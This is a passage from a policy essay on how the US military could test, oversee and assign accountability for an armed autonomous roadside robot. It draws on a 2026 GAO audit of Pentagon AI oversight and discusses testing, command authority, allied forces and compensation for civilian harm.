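*Silent operation* would run the software alongside a human crew without connecting it to the weapon, so its errors would kill no one. The software would record what it would have done, and the crew wouldn't see its output. Whenever it would have fired and the crew held back, engineers could search the spot in the morning. If they found a cleared ditch and no bomb, the software would probably have killed farmers.

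This seems to be the most useful of the four tests, but it is slow. If each post sees one ambiguous group of diggers a week, a single post would need almost 58 years to record 3,000 such groups, and 50 posts would need 60 weeks. The engineers might also miss a bomb, and insurgents wouldn't try to fool a robot that never shoots.

*Limited release* would come last. The robot might start with only a light and a loudspeaker, then be armed, but only on a track closed to civilians. The army would decide beforehand what would stop the trial, and a wrongful attack by one robot should halt every robot running the same software. If the robot makes 100 attacks and none is reported as wrongful, the army can be 95% confident that the rate of wrongful attacks is below about 3%, provided that every wrongful attack is reported. If only half are reported, it can be equally confident only that the rate is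 below about 6%.

### The October 2026 audit

In *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the Pentagon checks its AI projects. According to GAO, the Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026. These included automatic target recognition, but many AI projects aren't weapons.

The audit compared the Pentagon's practice with its own policy on "responsible AI". A 2021 memorandum set out six tenets for applying the department's ethical principles, and a 2022 plan divided the work into 64 tasks. GAO says a central office, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, gives guidance while the services and agencies do most of the work. The tenets aren't binding rules. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the 2021 document was a memo, not a department instruction,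 according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*.

GAO surveyed ten services and agencies about one project each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the fullest counts. Officials for four projects said none of the requirements matched the tenets. Seven officials said someone would continuously monitor the system's output after deployment, and three didn't know. Six had identified risks in using the system in operations, and four had not.

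The uncertain answers about monitoring are the most worrying for an armed robot, because a test result goes out of date when the software or the district changes. The risk figures are harder to interpret, because an office that has found a risk may just have looked harder than others. Czyz pointed out that some of the projects were at an early stage. The survey closed in August 2025, and GAO warned that ten projects can't represent the whole department.

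The projects' suppliers can also make testing difficult. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), an unsigned blog post about the audit, reports that the Air Force said in response that companies' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. If a supplier doesn't explain what an update changed, testers may have to treat the updated system as a new one.

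The central office has few people to help with this. Its Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 tasks were incomplete in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). A council meant to coordinate the work didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials from four services or agencies said that during the gap they had run into problems that more collaboration could have eased. GAO recommended giving the council a charter and dealing with the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed with both but had carried out neither by 22 October, a GAO representative told NPR.

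In a January speech quoted by KJZZ, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". That might be true of a weapon that shoots down missiles, where a delay could sink a ship. It is a poor argument for a robot beside a village road, because engineers can usually deal with a roadside bomb in the morning, while a wrong shot can do damage for years.

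His January strategy also directs the department to measure how new AI affects the mission. This could help test systems against intent, but only if "mission" means more than the number of bomb-layers stopped.

### Independent testers and the civilian-harm programme

Someone other than the buyer should run the tests. Congress created the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 partly because the services had an interest in passing their own weapons. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office cut from 94 people to 46, arguing that it duplicated work done elsewhere. Even if it has since regained some staff, an office of about that size would struggle to check autonomous weapons that change every month.

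In an earlier report, GAO found that most Pentagon policies on weapons testing didn't fully reflect practices such as repeated testing and getting feedback from users throughout development, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies*. With the roadside robot, for example, a sergeant might report that it has begun to point its gun at shepherds. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations. The Navy rejected one that would have made continuing feedback from users a formal part of test plans, saying that existing policy already required programmes to work with operators.

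The new Autonomous Warfare Command might do some of its own testing. A Senate bill would give a similar robotics command its own operational test authority, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. This would bring testers closer to the people who use the weapons, which would be consistent with GAO's earlier report. But the same command would be responsible both for getting cheap drones into service quickly and for judging whether they were ready.

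Testing for wrongful attacks depends on finding out about them, which was one purpose of the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan. Lloyd Austin, then defense secretary, began the plan in August 2022, a year after the Kabul strike. It put specialists in military headquarters, set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, and called for standard ways to report and investigate harm. It also addressed confirmation bias in targeting, which the Air Force's review had found in the Kabul strike. An instruction in December 2023 turned much of the plan into standing policy.

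In early 2025 the Pentagon moved to close the programme's policy office and the centre. Federal law requires the centre, so the Pentagon can't lawfully abolish it without Congress, though it can leave it with little to do. It is unclear how much of the programme still operated in late 2026. Whatever the new targeting doctrine says about civilian harm, someone still has to handle reports of it, such as a clinic's report of four deaths.

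### Who writes the intent

Congressman Don Bacon told a May 2025 hearing that the Pentagon often struggles with "too little clarity in who is responsible for what", Military Times reports. He was talking about AI in general, but the remark applies well to the doctrine on intent.

The Army's manual on mission command assumes that a commander explains the intent to another person. With a robot, someone would have to turn the written intent into settings, and that person might be a staff officer, a lawyer or a contractor's engineer who has never met the commander. Arkin's cemetery rule showed how much such a translation can change the meaning.

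There is also no common format for those settings. Executives Randy Yamada of Booz Allen Hamilton and Tom Schaefer of Shield AI want the Pentagon to create a standard way to give tasks to autonomous systems, much as USB became a standard for connecting computers. ExecutiveBiz's *Defense Executives Call for Unified Autonomy Standards* reports their warning that the services may otherwise buy machines that can't work together. Their companies presumably want to sell machines that follow the standard, but the problem seems real. A standard could easily include an area, a time limit and a list of targets, but it would be harder to agree on how to record that the governor needs one clan's cooperation.

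A simple check in the meantime would be to have an officer who hasn't seen the commander's paragraph read only the robot's settings and write down what the commander seems to want. If the officer writes "shoot everyone who digs", the settings don't reflect the commander's intent.

### Who may change or withdraw it

A higher commander can change a soldier's orders at any time, and the soldier can usually ask why. But the people who learn that the situation has changed may have no authority over the robot. The official who arranged the elders' talks, for example, can't command an American company. If the news has to pass through a brigade, a battalion and a company, and each takes an hour to act, the robot will remain free to fire for three hours after the talks begin, even if its communications link works perfectly.

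It would make sense to let many people suspend the robot's permission to fire, but only the responsible commander restore it. Those able to suspend it could include the governor's office, the local police and any soldier at the post. Insurgents might trick or threaten someone into suspending the permission, so the company would still need patrols and engineers who could cover the road.

Military Times' *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026) quotes Hegseth's memorandum, which says that the planned Autonomous Warfare Command will combine forces from the services "in support of geographic combatant commanders", the officers who run American operations in each region. The regional commander would presumably run the campaign, while another headquarters would shape how the machines behave. A software update meant to help drones find ships in the Pacific might also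 change how the robot interprets a man with a spade. Doctrine would need to specify whether the company commander, or anyone else in the campaign, could refuse that update.

A plan for the command's relationships with other forces was due by 30 October. Vincent reports deadlines from the later memo for other matters, such as career fields for robotics specialists, talks with Congress about the command's powers, and the choice of a commander by 7 January 2027. According to the memo, the secretary can delegate the authorities he already has if Congress doesn't pass the necessary legislation. Of these steps, only the plan for relationships with other forces might settle who may change a machine's intent.

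The Army is creating its own command for autonomous systems as well. Its acting secretary wants to field several types by fiscal 2028, including artillery and combat vehicles, but as of October the Army hadn't said how its command would fit with the larger one. If any of these weapons were to choose human targets, a 60-week silent trial would have to begin by about August 2027 to finish before the fiscal year ends in September 2028.

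### Units that want different things

Suppose a special forces team is hiding near the ditch, hoping to follow the three bomb-layers to the man who makes their bombs. The company's robot, a few hundred metres away, has orders to protect the road. If the robot shoots the bomb-layers, it serves the company's intent but ruins the team's operation.

Armies already divide up the ground to keep units from shooting each other. A headquarters can draw a *no-fire area*, for example, where others generally need its permission to shoot. Such measures cover where a unit may fire but not what it is trying to achieve. Machines can now do a lot of this coordination themselves. Yamada and Schaefer give the example of Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, in which software kept more than 100 drones out of each other's way during an attack deep inside Russia, although those drones were all carrying out the same plan.

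A cautious rule would let the robot fire only if every unit with an interest in the area allowed it. The special forces team could protect its secret by asking for a temporary no-fire area around the ditch without explaining why. The company would then have to hold back its patrol, so someone senior enough to know both plans would need to decide how long the restriction should last.

### What allied local forces may do

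The American counterinsurgency manual expects local forces to take over eventually, so they would probably share the robot's information long before they received the robot itself. Local police may know whose turn it is to use the water, but they may also belong to a clan that would welcome the shooting of its neighbours.

This suggests letting local forces supply information and veto attacks, but not choose a target without independent evidence. A false veto might let a bomb-layer escape, while a false accusation might kill a farmer. The manual predates these weapons and doesn't settle the matter. After a handover, American policy wouldn't bind the new owners, who could raise the civilian-harm ceiling or remove the local veto. The United States could make its help conditional on keeping those limits, but it would need a way to check the settings after its soldiers left.

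### Who investigates and who pays

American commanders normally order the first inquiry into an attack by their own forces. After a wrongful attack by the robot, the company that used it would have reason to blame the software, and the manufacturer to blame the company's settings, so the investigators should come from outside both. They would need the video, the exact software version, the settings and every message the robot sent or failed to receive. Before buying the weapon, the army would have to require the supplier to preserve these records.

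The records would show what the robot detected but might not identify the people it killed. Investigators would have to go to the village, as they should after any strike, and relatives would need a safe way to report a death to someone outside the unit that caused it.

The United States can make condolence payments without admitting that it broke the law, and it offered them to relatives of the people killed in Kabul. The same practice could cover an attack by a robot, so a family shouldn't have to wait for experts to agree on what went wrong in its neural network. It is less clear who would pay if American engineers maintained the robot, a local officer set its limits and a contractor's update caused the mistake. The simplest answer is for the government that deployed the robot to pay first and recover the money from the others later.
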